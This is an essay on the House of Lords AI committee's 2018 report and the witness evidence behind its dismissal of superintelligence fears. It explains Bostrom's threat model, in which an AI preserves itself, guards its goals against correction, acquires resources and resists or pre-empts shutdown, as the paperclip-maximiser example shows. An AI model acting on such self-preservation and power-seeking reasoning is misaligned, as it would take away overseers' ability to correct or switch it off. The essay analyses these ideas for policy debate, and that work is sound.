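# The House of Lords AI committee's dismissal of superintelligence fears in 2018

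## The inquiry of 2017 and the argument about superintelligence it faced

*AI in the UK* (2018) is the report of thirteen members of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, who spent most of a year studying what artificial intelligence would mean for the country. It mainly covers data, skills, jobs, health care and regulation. In a few sentences, the members also considered superintelligence, a machine intelligence that far surpasses human cognitive abilities across nearly all fields, and set it aside in favour of risks they thought more mundane. By then, several philosophers and scientists had been arguing for years that superintelligence posed an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future.

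### The committee and its evidence

A select committee is a group of members whom one House of Parliament appoints to investigate a subject and report on it. Anyone may send it written evidence, and it also calls witnesses to give oral evidence by answering members' questions in person. It makes recommendations but has no power to enact them. The government replies in writing and may reject them all. This reply can take months. *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* (2016), the UK Parliament's list of publications from an earlier House of Commons inquiry, shows that the committee reported on 12 October 2016 and the government responded on 16 January 2017.

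The House of Lords set up its AI committee on 29 June 2017 to consider the "economic, ethical and social implications" of progress in the field. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chaired it. The other twelve members included the sociologist Lord Giddens, the science writer Viscount Ridley, the film producer Lord Puttnam and the Bishop of Oxford. Mateja Jamnik, a Cambridge computer scientist, was its specialist adviser. Angélica Agredo Montealegre, a doctoral student at King's College London, researched the history of British government policy on AI for part of the inquiry.

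The committee issued its call for evidence on 19 July and received 223 written submissions. Between October and December 2017 it heard 57 witnesses over 22 sessions. Members also visited the AI company DeepMind in London and met academics at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, who study the opportunities and risks of AI over the coming decades. A data science firm taught them how to program a neural network, a type of software loosely modelled on the brain that is behind most of the recent progress in AI.

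Five questions guided the inquiry: how AI affects everyday life, what opportunities it offers the United Kingdom, what risks it carries, how to engage the public, and what ethical issues it raises. None of them mentioned superintelligence, though witnesses could raise it in response to the question about risks.

The House of Lords committee adopted the government's description of AI as technology that performs tasks which would otherwise require human intelligence, such as visual perception, speech recognition and translation. It added that current systems could usually learn or adapt. The committee distinguished narrow AI, which performs only specific tasks, sometimes better than people, from artificial general intelligence (AGI, or "general AI"), which would think, or convincingly simulate all the intellectual capacities of a human being, and might surpass them. Unless it stated otherwise,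 the committee used "AI" to mean narrow AI, including when it discussed the risks of AI.

### Bostrom's argument

The best-known case for worrying about superintelligence came from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and later gave evidence to the Lords. His book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* came out in July 2014. Its argument has several steps that make different sorts of claims. It is useful to consider them separately, because someone can accept that something is possible but think it improbable, or think it probable but a century away.

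The argument begins with the possibility of a machine that matches human ability in all areas and then exceeds it. The Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), a summary of the book, introduces this idea by comparing people with gorillas. Other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, but people have cleverer brains, so the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. Our fate could likewise come to depend more on a machine with greater general intelligence than on us.

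Bostrom was cautious about dates. In the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014), he called the arrival of superintelligence this century "somewhat likely" and added that nobody knew for sure. Most of the book is about what would happen afterwards. When an interviewer asked how long we had, he answered "Nobody knows" (*Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, 2014). He cited a survey of AI experts whose median view gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence, a lower bar than superintelligence, by the middle of the century. The first step of his argument is thus that superintelligence is possible, with a loose estimate of when it might arrive, and the rest of the argument does not depend on that estimate. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book for the journal *Futures*, noted that the case does not require advanced AI to be near.

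The second step is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be wise, or even decent. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the paper where he worked out the thesis before the book, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. An agent could use that skill to count grains of sand on a beach just as well as to cure disease.

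Bostrom argued that even if moral truths exist, a sufficiently intelligent being would not necessarily grasp them or be moved by them. A system could be superb at planning but lack whatever further faculty moral understanding requires, or it could have some other desire strong enough to override what it understood. He allowed exceptions. A very simple system could not hold very complicated goals, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid and could alter itself might not stay intelligent for long.

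The orthogonality thesis is that a brilliant machine could have a worthless goal, not that anyone is likely to build one. Bostrom also addressed likelihood, arguing that a system with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. That is a judgement about engineering, and one could reject it and still accept the thesis.

With the third step the argument moves from the possible to the likely. According to what Bostrom called the instrumental convergence thesis, certain intermediate aims are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to adopt them. He discussed five:

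- Self-preservation. An agent with a goal that lies in the future can usually do more for it by still being around.
- Keeping its goals intact. An agent whose goal changes tomorrow will stop working for today's goal, so it has a reason now to prevent the change.
- Becoming more intelligent, since better reasoning tends to produce better plans.
- Better technology, which turns the same inputs into more of whatever the agent is after.
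- More resources. Even a machine that had only to make 32 paperclips could use spare resources to check, and check again, that there really were 32.

In the interview, Bostrom imagined a superintelligent agent that maximises the number of paperclips. Even without malice or a survival instinct, it might eliminate people because they could switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and because their bodies contain atoms it could use. He thought trying to switch it off would be a poor defence, since a system much cleverer than us would anticipate the attempt.

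Bostrom qualified the thesis more in the paper than in the interview. He wrote that agents sometimes have good reason to change their own goals, for instance to make a promise credible to others. Expansion may not be worth the effort for agents that can't expand easily, or for those that face rivals of similar power. The thesis predicts only the sort of advantage a capable agent would seek, not its particular actions.

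In the interview, Bostrom also made a stronger and more quotable claim, that most final goals an artificial agent might have would lead to humanity's destruction if the agent were capable enough to achieve them fully. "Most" here refers to the proportion of possible goals, not the chance that a real project ends badly, because engineers do not choose goals at random. To draw a conclusion about real projects, Bostrom needed a further premise, that designers trying to specify a good goal would probably fail unless they made real progress first. He argued that nobody yet knew how to do it and that several superficially plausible approaches were known not to work. This is probably where a sceptic has most room to disagree.

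The argument also rests on a strong premise about capability, that the machine would have the means to act on its aims. The philosopher Gregor Betz stated this premise separately when he reconstructed the book's reasoning in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz 2017). He wrote that an early superintelligence would have the cognitive and physical means to control any resources on earth, including people. Bostrom replied to doubters that a system with no body could still manipulate humans into doing things for it.

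The last step in the argument is that a machine able to do AI research can improve its own design, and each improved version can improve it further, so its ability may rise very quickly in what the literature calls an intelligence explosion. The first such system might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else before anyone could respond. The preface to *Superintelligence* warns that we may "only get one chance", because a system with the wrong goals would resist having them corrected, whereas makers of an ordinary technology can fix it when it goes wrong. *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, Reason's review of the book, said that the problem of control therefore needs to be solved before anyone switches the machine on.

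This is a claim about likelihood and about the speed of the transition, however distant its start. A slow transition, with many comparable systems and people correcting mistakes along the way, would weaken the argument considerably. Bostrom also discussed that alternative in an interview that Noema published as *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*. He hedged his conclusion accordingly. In Betz's reconstruction, an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility, and existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of one. "Default" means what happens if nobody solves the control problem, and the final third of the book discusses how people might solve it.

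### What AI could do in 2017, and why people were afraid of it

No machine that existed at the time of the inquiry resembled the one in this argument. AI's showpiece was AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that in March 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Many researchers had regarded the board game as a grand challenge for AI. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) pointed out that AlphaGo could only play Go. The program also could not explain its moves, one of which was so odd that commentators took it for a malfunction.

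Elsewhere the gains were in perception. From the mid-2000s a group led by Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto had shown that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, beat older methods at recognising images and speech. The House of Lords committee attributed the rapid progress since then to more data, more computing power and better algorithms. By 2017 such systems sorted email, flagged fraudulent card payments and were starting to read x-rays. Language was a weak point, because although machine translation had improved, the Commons committee observed that it still handled syntax poorly and involved no understanding of what a text meant. No capable general-purpose language model existed yet. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design that later language models are based on, in the same month that the Lords appointed their committee, and OpenAI released its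 first GPT model two months after the report came out.

Bostrom did not dispute any of this. In 2014 he had described existing AI as mostly specialised, with a few experimental general systems that were too slow and inefficient to be useful in practice. He disagreed with the sceptics about how much one can infer about later systems from existing ones.

The disagreement was public because famous people had joined it. Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote in 2014 that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake ever". Elon Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" and gave $10 million for research on making it safe. Many specialists were unimpressed. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that prominent AI researchers found Bostrom's views implausible, or a distraction from the technology's near-term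 benefits and moral dilemmas, at a time when AI could barely guide a robot to open a door. The distraction claim, that attention to superintelligence draws attention away from nearer harms, was therefore circulating well before the Lords took evidence. Bostrom had also made a counter-complaint by then, writing in *A Difficult Topic* (2015) that people formed opinions on machine intelligence too quickly and kept bringing up science fiction films.

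### The Commons inquiry of 2016

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had already opened an inquiry into robotics and AI in March 2016. Its 67 written submissions included a joint one from four organisations concerned with existential risk, among them Bostrom's institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. On 24 May the committee held a hearing, which it published as *Oral evidence* (2016), and the two panels gave noticeably different answers.

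The first panel consisted of researchers and research funders. Nick Jennings, for the Royal Society, said general AI was "an extremely long way away". The MP Graham Stringer apologised for asking the "Terminator" question of whether AI could get out of control, as in the film. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, gave a mild form of the distraction claim, replying that focusing too much on science fiction meant missing the present impact on jobs and growth. Jennings doubted that anyone in the room would be troubled by such a thing in their lifetime. Pressed on the more distant future, Philip Nelson of Research Councils UK said only that it was hard to predict and that proper regulation would prevent such scenarios.

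Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute spoke on the second panel. He agreed that it was very hard to be confident about dates, but cited several surveys in which the average expert gave AI a 50% chance of reaching human level in almost all domains by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance in the 2020s. He acknowledged that people who choose to work in a field may be optimistic about it. Even if such AI was decades off, he said, it could transform society so much that it deserved attention now. For most technologies it would be too early for safety research, which gets easier once there is something built to study, but he considered AI an exception because the change could be so large. Reasonable people disagreed about whether aligning powerful systems with human interests would be easy or hard, he said, and it would be wrong simply to assume that it was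 easy.

He said it was too early for a definitive answer to the long-term questions, and that legislators should not try to write one. He asked the MPs only to check that rules made for current systems would still work if the systems became radically more capable, and to support research. By 2016 a parliamentary committee had heard a version of the argument that was less alarming than talk of the demon and the Terminator, and that required no belief in imminent danger.

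The report that followed in October reflected a small part of this argument. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee quoted Hawking's warning, recorded a continuing debate over when general AI might arrive and whether it was possible, and cited the Oxford and Cambridge institutes as evidence of British intellectual leadership. Its conclusions on ethics and governance list verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety as the issues needing attention, but make no finding on superintelligence. The committee thought it too soon for sector-wide regulation but vital that scrutiny begin at once. It recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose duties would include advising on "any regulation required on limits to its progression". The existential-risk organisations had also asked for a commission, modelled on Baroness Warnock's inquiry into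 the ethics of IVF in the 1980s. Tania Mathias, the acting chair, told reporters that AI was still narrow but that "science fiction is slowly becoming science fact", according to Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*.

The Lords committee named this report first among those it sought to build on. The committee's one-paragraph summary of the report covers digital skills, the advice against early regulation and the proposed commission, but leaves out the evidence on general AI.

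## What the witnesses told the committee

Nick Bostrom was one of three witnesses at the committee's first hearing, on 10 October 2017, but nobody asked about superintelligence or existential risk, and he did not raise either subject. The other two witnesses were the computer scientists Dame Wendy Hall of Southampton, who was co-chairing a review of AI for the government, and Michael Wooldridge, head of the computer science department at Oxford. Twelve of the committee's thirteen members attended, including Viscount Ridley, who had travelled to Mexico the year before to debate with Bostrom.

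### The hearing of 10 October 2017

Part of the reason is the period the members asked about. In Bostrom, Hall and Wooldridge's *Oral evidence (QQ1–8)* (2017), the transcript of the session, Lord Clement-Jones begins by asking for the biggest opportunities and risks of AI "over the coming decade". The later questions concerned government support, jobs, personal data, ethics, international cooperation and national strategy. The Bishop of Oxford's question about regulation was also about now or the next decade. The session had to finish promptly at 4.45, and by the end the chairman wanted answers of a couple of sentences.

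Bostrom limited his predictions to the next ten years. He expected basic research to shed light on how the human brain works, and thought the big technology companies could apply AI first, in search and advertising. He said self-driving cars might begin to affect society. He also mentioned autonomous weapons and surveillance, including the facial recognition software that China was introducing to monitor the public, but did not discuss the harm they might do. Hall then remarked that most of his examples were pretty negative. She emphasised the benefits for health, though she also listed bias, job losses and the difficulty of holding algorithms to account.

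The next day, AI Business' *UK House of Lords AI Committee Releases Massive Bank of Statements* (2017) described all three academics as "ecstatic" about what AI could do for the British economy, which is a strange description of Bostrom's answers. Wooldridge complained in *Mike Wooldridge speaks on AI at The House of Lords*, his account of the day for an Oxford magazine, that some reports had presented him as an uncritical flag-waver for AI.

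When Clement-Jones asked about the limits of the technology, Bostrom said that it was good at recognising patterns but had very little ability to reason, use common sense or "truly understand concepts and language". He called its progress on those problems over the next decade "an open question". He also thought that offshoring or Amazon's effect on shops might displace more workers than AI over ten years, so the government should have a general labour market policy rather than one aimed at AI.

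Wooldridge was more sceptical than Bostrom about superintelligence but bolder about the near future. He said of driverless cars that "The technology is solved", that they could plausibly be on British motorways within five years, and that they would be the norm within 20. Bostrom's caution about the next few years was consistent with his view of AI's distant future, the most alarming of any witness's, because his argument about superintelligence does not depend on its arriving soon. But a member who knew his views only from this hearing would have had little idea that he was so alarmed.

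Bostrom came closest to discussing superintelligence when answering the Bishop of Oxford. He agreed with Wooldridge, who had just advised against a general AI law, then added that it might not be too early to think about the longer-term prospects, "these more radical visions of what will happen if one really succeeds". He wanted a commitment that the "transition to the machine intelligence era" would benefit all of humanity, rather than one corporation or one nation. He said this was not relevant to existing AI systems and that he was not proposing a law for the following year. In his closing remarks he again urged Britain to take a moral lead, with a long-term vision of AI as a public good.

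Bostrom therefore told the members that the long term mattered, but not why he thought it dangerous. The ten-year questions don't fully explain this, because he raised the long term himself twice, both times as a hope. He may have judged that a constructive message would be more effective with the Lords. He had not changed his mind about the danger. According to a summary by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, he argued at a meeting in Parliament in July 2018 that general AI could emerge within a few decades and that failing to control it was a potentially existential risk.

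### General AI and the Chinese room

The members pressed the witnesses on whether general AI was coming. Hall had explained that current systems learn from data. Ridley took this to mean that they no longer needed built-in expert knowledge and so "can learn anything". He asked how that fitted with Wooldridge's written claim that there had been essentially no progress in general AI. Hall interrupted to say that someone still had to program the systems to learn.

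Wooldridge called general AI "the big dream of AI", the Hollywood dream of conscious, self-aware machines that could hold conversations like the one in the room. He said all the real progress of the past decade had been on narrow tasks such as recognising faces. For a task like that, developers can collect many examples of doing it right and doing it wrong, and the program learns from them. He admitted he was being "possibly provocative" in saying there had been no substantial progress towards general AI. It was "not in sight at the moment", he said, but that did not make it impossible. He put the point a little more strongly in his magazine article, where he saw no path to general AI.

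Ridley and Wooldridge were to some extent talking about different things. Ridley meant the method of learning, which engineers can apply to many tasks, while Wooldridge meant the finished program, which does only the task it was trained to do. In 2017 the methods were becoming more general, but the programs were still narrow. Wooldridge's observation is good evidence about the field at the time, but much weaker evidence about the future without some further reason to think that the methods would stop short of general ability. He did not offer one at the hearing.

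His definition also combined consciousness with ability, and only ability matters to Bostrom's argument. Bostrom's book defines superintelligence by "cognitive performance", not consciousness, in a passage that *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes. A machine that plans well enough to get hold of resources and resist being switched off would be dangerous whether or not it was aware of anything. Even if Wooldridge was right that conscious machines were not in sight, that would not answer Bostrom's worry. His point about narrow programs is relevant to it, because it concerns what machines can do. Language models now hold conversations of the sort Wooldridge described while people still dispute whether any machine is conscious, so it was a mistake to treat conversation and consciousness as a single goal.

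Lord Giddens thought Wooldridge's assertion "rather central" and asked whether the obstacle was only a lack of progress or a matter of logic. He had in mind the Chinese room, an argument that the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. In it, a person who knows no Chinese sits alone in a room with an enormous rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the characters by shape, copies out the reply that the rules prescribe and passes it back. The people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker, but the person in the room understands neither the questions nor the answers.

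Searle argued that a computer is in the same position because it too handles symbols purely by their form. Rules for arranging symbols (syntax) are not enough to give them meaning (semantics), so running a program, however good, cannot by itself amount to understanding.

Giddens said that to master meaning, you have to be an agent in the real world with "a saturated knowledge of human society", and he did not see how AI could ever reach that point. Wooldridge said this was not a small question. Clement-Jones told Bostrom to treat the hearing as a seminar and answer the question.

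Bostrom replied that AI had changed since philosophers first made such objections. In older systems, a programmer might use the letter A to stand for "apple". The computer could draw logical conclusions about A without understanding what an apple was or being able to recognise one. A newer system learns its representation of an apple from a large number of pictures. Developers can also build an artificial agent that moves around a virtual environment and handles virtual apples, or a robot that handles real ones. The system's symbol for an apple is then connected to what apples look like and what one can do with them. Bostrom called such symbols "grounded representations".

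This is a better answer to Giddens than to Searle. If meaning requires contact with the world, a robot that picks up apples has some of that contact, though Bostrom did not say how a machine would acquire the knowledge of human society that Giddens also required. Searle had considered this reply and rejected it. He argued that a camera only sends more symbols into the room, and that the person inside could process them by the rulebook without knowing that they came from an apple. Many philosophers disagree with him, some because they think the whole system of person and rulebook might understand Chinese even if the person does not.

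It hardly matters for the committee's purposes who is right about Searle. His thought experiment assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's and denies only that there is understanding behind them, so it cannot show that a machine will be unable to do something. Giddens said the issue was important for how far AI would intrude into job markets, but an employer could use a machine that translated letters well without understanding them. As for existential risk, a lack of understanding in Searle's sense would not prevent a machine from carrying out a harmful plan.

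Giddens's own claim is more relevant here if he meant that a machine without experience of the world and of society would make mistakes that people do not. That prediction about performance had plenty of support in 2017. Bostrom himself had just said that AI did not truly understand concepts or language, though he and Giddens disagreed about whether it always would lack that understanding.

Responding to a question from Lord Levene about human evolution, Bostrom said that people who see a robot do one task tend to assume it can do everything else that a human with that skill could do. This is a mistake, because abilities that come together in humans and animals may not come together in machines. That is a reason not to be over-impressed by a program that plays Go, or too reassured by a machine's failures, since a system might be hopeless at some things any child can do and still be far better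 than us at others.

Wooldridge's own fears, which he listed in his article as unemployment, privacy and autonomous weapons, did not involve general AI. At the hearing he gave probably the best case anyone made that day for worrying about machines with very little intelligence. He described a "flying landmine", a cheap drone carrying explosives, a camera and a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer. It would fly around London until it detected any human being, then fly down and explode. The software would only need to recognise a person, and he said "a smart masters student" could already build it.

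### The written submissions

The committee had invited written evidence on a longer period than it asked about at the hearing. In the House of Lords' *Call for evidence* (2017), it asked how AI was likely to develop over the next 5, 10 and 20 years, and whether the current excitement was warranted. It also asked for "pragmatic solutions" and practical examples, in no more than six sides of A4. The ethical topics it suggested were privacy, consent, safety, diversity and the effect on democracy. Safety was the closest of these to existential risk.

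Several respondents doubted there was anything to fear in the long term. Besides Wooldridge, they included Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Australia, and John Naughton, a British academic and newspaper technology columnist. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, went further. In *Response to the Call for Evidence by the House of Lords*, Wallace (2017) said it saw little to no evidence for "hyperbolic fears" about AI, such as cataclysmic job losses, loss of privacy, bias and abuse, and "even human extinction and enslavement". He urged policymakers not to restrict the supply of data with overzealous protection rules.

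Wallace's position differs from the distraction claim because he thought the nearer harms were exaggerated too. Anyone who already considered biased algorithms a real problem in 2017 had reason to be wary of his list and to ask for a separate argument about extinction.

Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath who also submitted evidence, made such an argument at the same July meeting as Bostrom (Bryson 2018). Intelligence requires computation, which takes time, energy and space. The number of possible plans also grows so fast with their length that no machine could search them all. This counts against an all-knowing machine, though a system would not need to be all-knowing to plan better than people.

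On the other side were Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and two centres in Cambridge. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), a comment written the day after the committee reported, noted that Bostrom "didn't go into the risks" as a witness, but that his institute's written evidence was explicit about long-term AI safety and offered help with policy. Its safety concerns did not come up at the hearing, but Ridley quoted the institute's recommendation that the government commit to developing AI "for the common good", which would signal British leadership. He asked whether Britain could attract researchers by settling the ethics early, as it had done for reproductive technology with the Warnock report. Bostrom doubted that anyone could work out all the ethics of AI in advance, but thought that a reputation for responsibility would attract talent.

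Beard (2017), in *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, was more direct. Simon Beard worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and five other researchers contributed to his submission. In one of its three sections, Beard answered the committee's question about ethics by discussing the potential for future advances in AI to pose catastrophic risk. In another, he discussed what governments could do about such risks and warned that intervention could also make the problem worse.

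Beard and his colleagues began with the benefits of AI. They argued that the committee should care about how these were distributed as well as how large they were, and they addressed its question about who was gaining most and least. They worked on existential risk for a living but put inequality first, which is some evidence against the distraction claim, at least as a claim about the researchers themselves. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk also mentions a submission from its sister organisation, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, written mainly by that centre's director, Stephen Cave.

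The committee did receive the case for concern about the long term, but mostly in writing. According to UK Parliament's *Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee publishes written evidence*, it had accepted 207 submissions by October 2017, and a single argument is easy to overlook among that many. Nobody discussed this one with Bostrom at the hearing, so Wooldridge, who was sitting beside him, never had to answer it.

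### The visits to DeepMind and Cambridge

Members also heard about general AI from people who were trying to build it. On 13 September 2017, four weeks before the first hearing, eight of them, including Ridley and Giddens, visited DeepMind's London offices and met two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. According to the committee's note of the visit, one of DeepMind's objectives was to build the first machine that could learn to do any task. Their hosts told them that AI was in its infancy and that no one could fully comprehend the capabilities of the systems that people might create.

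They also watched a demonstration of a program learning to play the arcade game Breakout. Over hundreds of games it taught itself to win more quickly than a human player. Ridley may have been thinking of this when he said such systems could learn anything.

DeepMind's ambition was not evidence that it would succeed, and an AI company has obvious reasons to sound ambitious. DeepMind's other messages were reassuring. It expected AI to assist people in their work rather than replace them, and worried that governments would regulate too early. Much of the visit concerned practical projects, such as an app that helped doctors react quickly to kidney injury and a system that cut the energy used to cool a Google data centre by up to 40%. Still, the members now knew that a leading laboratory was deliberately pursuing general AI and did not claim to know what would result. Wooldridge judged that goal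 to be "not in sight", but some very capable people were working towards it a few miles from where he spoke.

The historical appendix to the committee's report supports Wooldridge's view. It calls James Lighthill's assessments "arguably prescient". Lighthill was a mathematician whose critical review of AI for a British research council appeared in 1973. The appendix points out that nobody had built a general-purpose system in the twentieth century. Many people in the field still did not consider it a feasible goal, according to the appendix, although DeepMind evidently did.

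On 16 November six members went to Cambridge. Christopher Bishop, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory there, told them that AI was overhyped, although a transformational moment in software development was under way. At the Leverhulme Centre, their last stop of the day, academic director Huw Price said that the centre had to cover both short-term and long-term issues. Price had written to the earlier Commons inquiry about superintelligence. In *Written evidence submitted by Professor Huw Price (ROB0031)*, he recalled that Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good had both been convinced that machines would one day be smarter than humans.

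Sarah Dillon, who led the centre's work on stories about AI, told the Lords that the real issues were systems that were incompetent or whose values were "not sufficiently aligned to society", rather than malevolent machines. Misaligned values are also the central problem in Bostrom's argument, and his paperclip maximiser is not malevolent either. But Dillon seems to have been thinking mainly of less powerful systems, and of how hard it is to build in a society's values when the society is unclear about them.

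Her colleague Kanta Dihal made a related point about Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the rules that govern robots in his fiction. People often cite the laws as a model for regulation, and Dihal told the committee that the US Navy had used rules based on them. Yet Asimov's stories are usually about flaws in the laws and their unintended consequences.

Another group at the centre studied the kinds of intelligence found in nature. Its members said that current understanding of intelligence was extremely limited, and that there were no good benchmarks for assessing the progress of projects like AlphaGo. If they were right, it was hard to say with much confidence how far off general AI was. That would cast doubt on Wooldridge's claim that there had been no substantial progress towards it, and equally on any claim that there had been a lot.

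The members also met three researchers who worked on existential risk: Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shahar Avin and Martina Kunz. They spoke about "bad actors" who might misuse AI, such as hackers, who could use it to personalise their attacks on a much greater scale than before. They also said countries might enter an arms race or a new Cold War over the technology. They wanted international development to become more collaborative but were not optimistic about the chances of international restrictions. All three had contributed to Beard's submission on catastrophic risk and could have explained the long-term danger to the Lords, but the discussion was about other subjects, as it had been with Bostrom a month earlier.

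## What the report said and whether its reasoning holds

The House of Lords committee gave its verdict on superintelligence in a single sentence on page 6 of a report of about 180 pages. It wrote in the Summary that many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". The members had discussed a world without work and the prospect of machines that far surpass our cognitive abilities, but they believed the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature".

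The committee gave no reasons there. The closest it came was in two passages of the main text. In one, paragraphs 14 to 16, it defined general AI and then left it out of scope. It explained that recent progress had been in narrow systems, which would probably affect people's lives most, whereas there had been "little to no progress" towards general AI. Its only cited source for this was Michael Wooldridge's written evidence.

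The other passage is paragraph 43, in a chapter on public engagement, where the committee reported witnesses' views. Many complained that Hollywood and sensational journalism had given the public an unduly negative view of AI. Some added that people were concentrating on threats that were "still remote", such as superintelligent general AI, instead of more immediate ones. The committee attributed this last point to John Naughton and Toby Walsh, and neither endorsed nor questioned it. In paragraph 50, the committee itself concluded that media coverage was occasionally sensationalist, and that the government should not interfere with it but should build public trust and explain the risks. None of the recommendations in the report's chapters on risk and governance concerns superintelligence.

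The verdict in the Summary can mean two things. The committee had said that "AI" would mean narrow AI unless it stated otherwise. If so, the verdict is close to true by definition, because a machine that can only do specific tasks can't far surpass us at nearly everything. But the members were also telling people who feared superintelligence that their fears were unrealistic, and for that they needed an argument. They never set one out. The likeliest reconstruction has four premises:

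1. There has been little or no progress towards general AI.
2. Earlier booms in AI ended in disappointment, so this one may too.
3. A remote threat deserves little attention now.
4. Attention to superintelligence comes at the expense of nearer harms.

### Progress towards general AI

The first premise was fair as a description of the products of 2018, but the committee's basis for it was questionable. At the October hearing, Wooldridge had described general AI as the dream of conscious, self-aware machines. If he meant the same thing in writing, the committee used a statement about conscious machines to support a claim about capable ones. Its own definition required only that a machine think, "or at least simulate convincingly", all that people can do intellectually. Neither a convincing simulation nor the machine in Bostrom's argument has to be conscious.

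The committee recognised this kind of mistake when the Ministry of Defence made it. The ministry defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics at Sheffield, told the committee that this bar was so high it made the definition effectively meaningless. The members agreed that the definition was out of step with those of other governments, which were mostly based on how far a human supervised the weapon, and noted that it might even imply some level of sentience. A drone that chooses its own targets is dangerous whether or not it understands anything, and the members could have applied the same reasoning to general AI.

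There was also some evidence of progress, at least in methods. UK Human Rights Blog's *Can we build AI that doesn't turn on us?* (2018), a comment on the report from a blog run by a barristers' chambers, drew attention to AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. Its more general design let it learn chess as well as Go, and it beat the best existing chess programs within a day. The committee needed to discuss this kind of evidence before it wrote "little to no progress" on one professor's word, even though two board games are a very small part of human intelligence and a sceptic could reasonably call this little progress.

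Even if the premise is true, it tells us little about the future. In paragraph 367 the committee wrote that the pace at which AI would grow was "unpredictable", and recommended a national policy framework partly for that reason. If the pace was unpredictable, the members had little reason to be confident that general AI was far away.

### The record of boom and bust

The committee presented the history of AI largely as a series of unmet promises. In the 1960s Marvin Minsky, one of the field's pioneers, claimed that the challenge of machine intelligence would be solved "within a generation". Scepticism grew in the 1970s. In the 1980s companies adopted expert systems, programs that followed rules taken from human specialists. Enthusiasm then faded, and the American defence research agency DARPA cut its AI funding by a third between 1987 and 1989.

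In paragraph 31 the committee concluded from this history that the present excitement was unlikely to last indefinitely and that "a note of caution" would be wise. It still expected interest and investment to persist this time, because so many commercial products already used AI. The committee did not present the history as an argument against general AI, but it probably helps to explain why the members thought the fears were unrealistic.

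The record is a good reason to distrust confident promises about dates, but it can't show that general AI is impossible or even far off. Someone who had said every year since 1956 that it was not coming soon would have been right every time, but would be just as confident the year before it arrives, if it ever does. The earlier failures also had particular causes. Expert systems were expensive to update, became less accurate as their makers added rules, and could not capture what specialists know but can't put into words. Neural networks learn from data instead, so the failure of expert systems is only weak evidence that they will fail too.

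The committee qualified the history in its footnotes. It cited Luke Muehlhauser of the Open Philanthropy Project, who had argued that some accounts exaggerated the hype of the 1960s and that many computer scientists had made far more moderate predictions. A few researchers remembered the first "AI winter", the slump of the 1970s, as a boom time. If he was right, the field as a whole had a better record than its most quotable members, whose predictions had been poor.

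Experts have been wrong in the other direction too. The Entrepreneurs Network, a think tank, reminded the Lords that Ernest Rutherford, the father of nuclear physics, had dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933. There are many such examples on both sides, and they are a reason to be very uncertain about dates, as Bostrom had said he was.

### Whether a remote threat can wait

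Leaving remote threats until later has some merit. Long-range forecasts are usually poor, and people who prepare decades ahead may prepare for the wrong thing. Owen Cotton-Barratt conceded to MPs in 2016 that safety research gets easier once there are actual systems to study. A committee with less than a year to work also has to leave things out.

When to start preparing for general AI depends on how long the preparation takes as well as how far away general AI is. If it is 40 years away and making it safe takes ten, people can wait 30 years. If making it safe takes 50, they are already late. Nobody in 2018 knew either number. The Entrepreneurs Network cited a survey in which AI researchers on average gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at all tasks within 45 years. Surveys like this are weak evidence, but 45 years is too soon for a government to ignore, and the researchers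 presumably thought there was some chance of it happening much sooner.

The size of the threat matters too. About 7.6 billion people were alive in 2018, so a 1% chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 76 million lives, even without counting future generations. The bigger the possible disaster, the less likely it needs to be before it deserves attention, a principle summed up well in the title of an essay on risk assessment, *Big bang, low bar*. The usual objection is that with stakes this large, any made-up probability gives an enormous expected loss, so the calculation can justify worrying about almost anything. That is a good argument against unlimited spending, but a weak one against the research funding and future-proof rules that Cotton-Barratt had asked for.

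The committee was willing to prepare for a distant technology when it could see something useful to do, as it did with autonomous weapons. The Ministry of Defence held that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and were not likely to "for many years, if at all". The committee sensibly still wanted a new definition within eight months, because countries were already discussing restrictions and Britain could not take much part without agreeing on terms.

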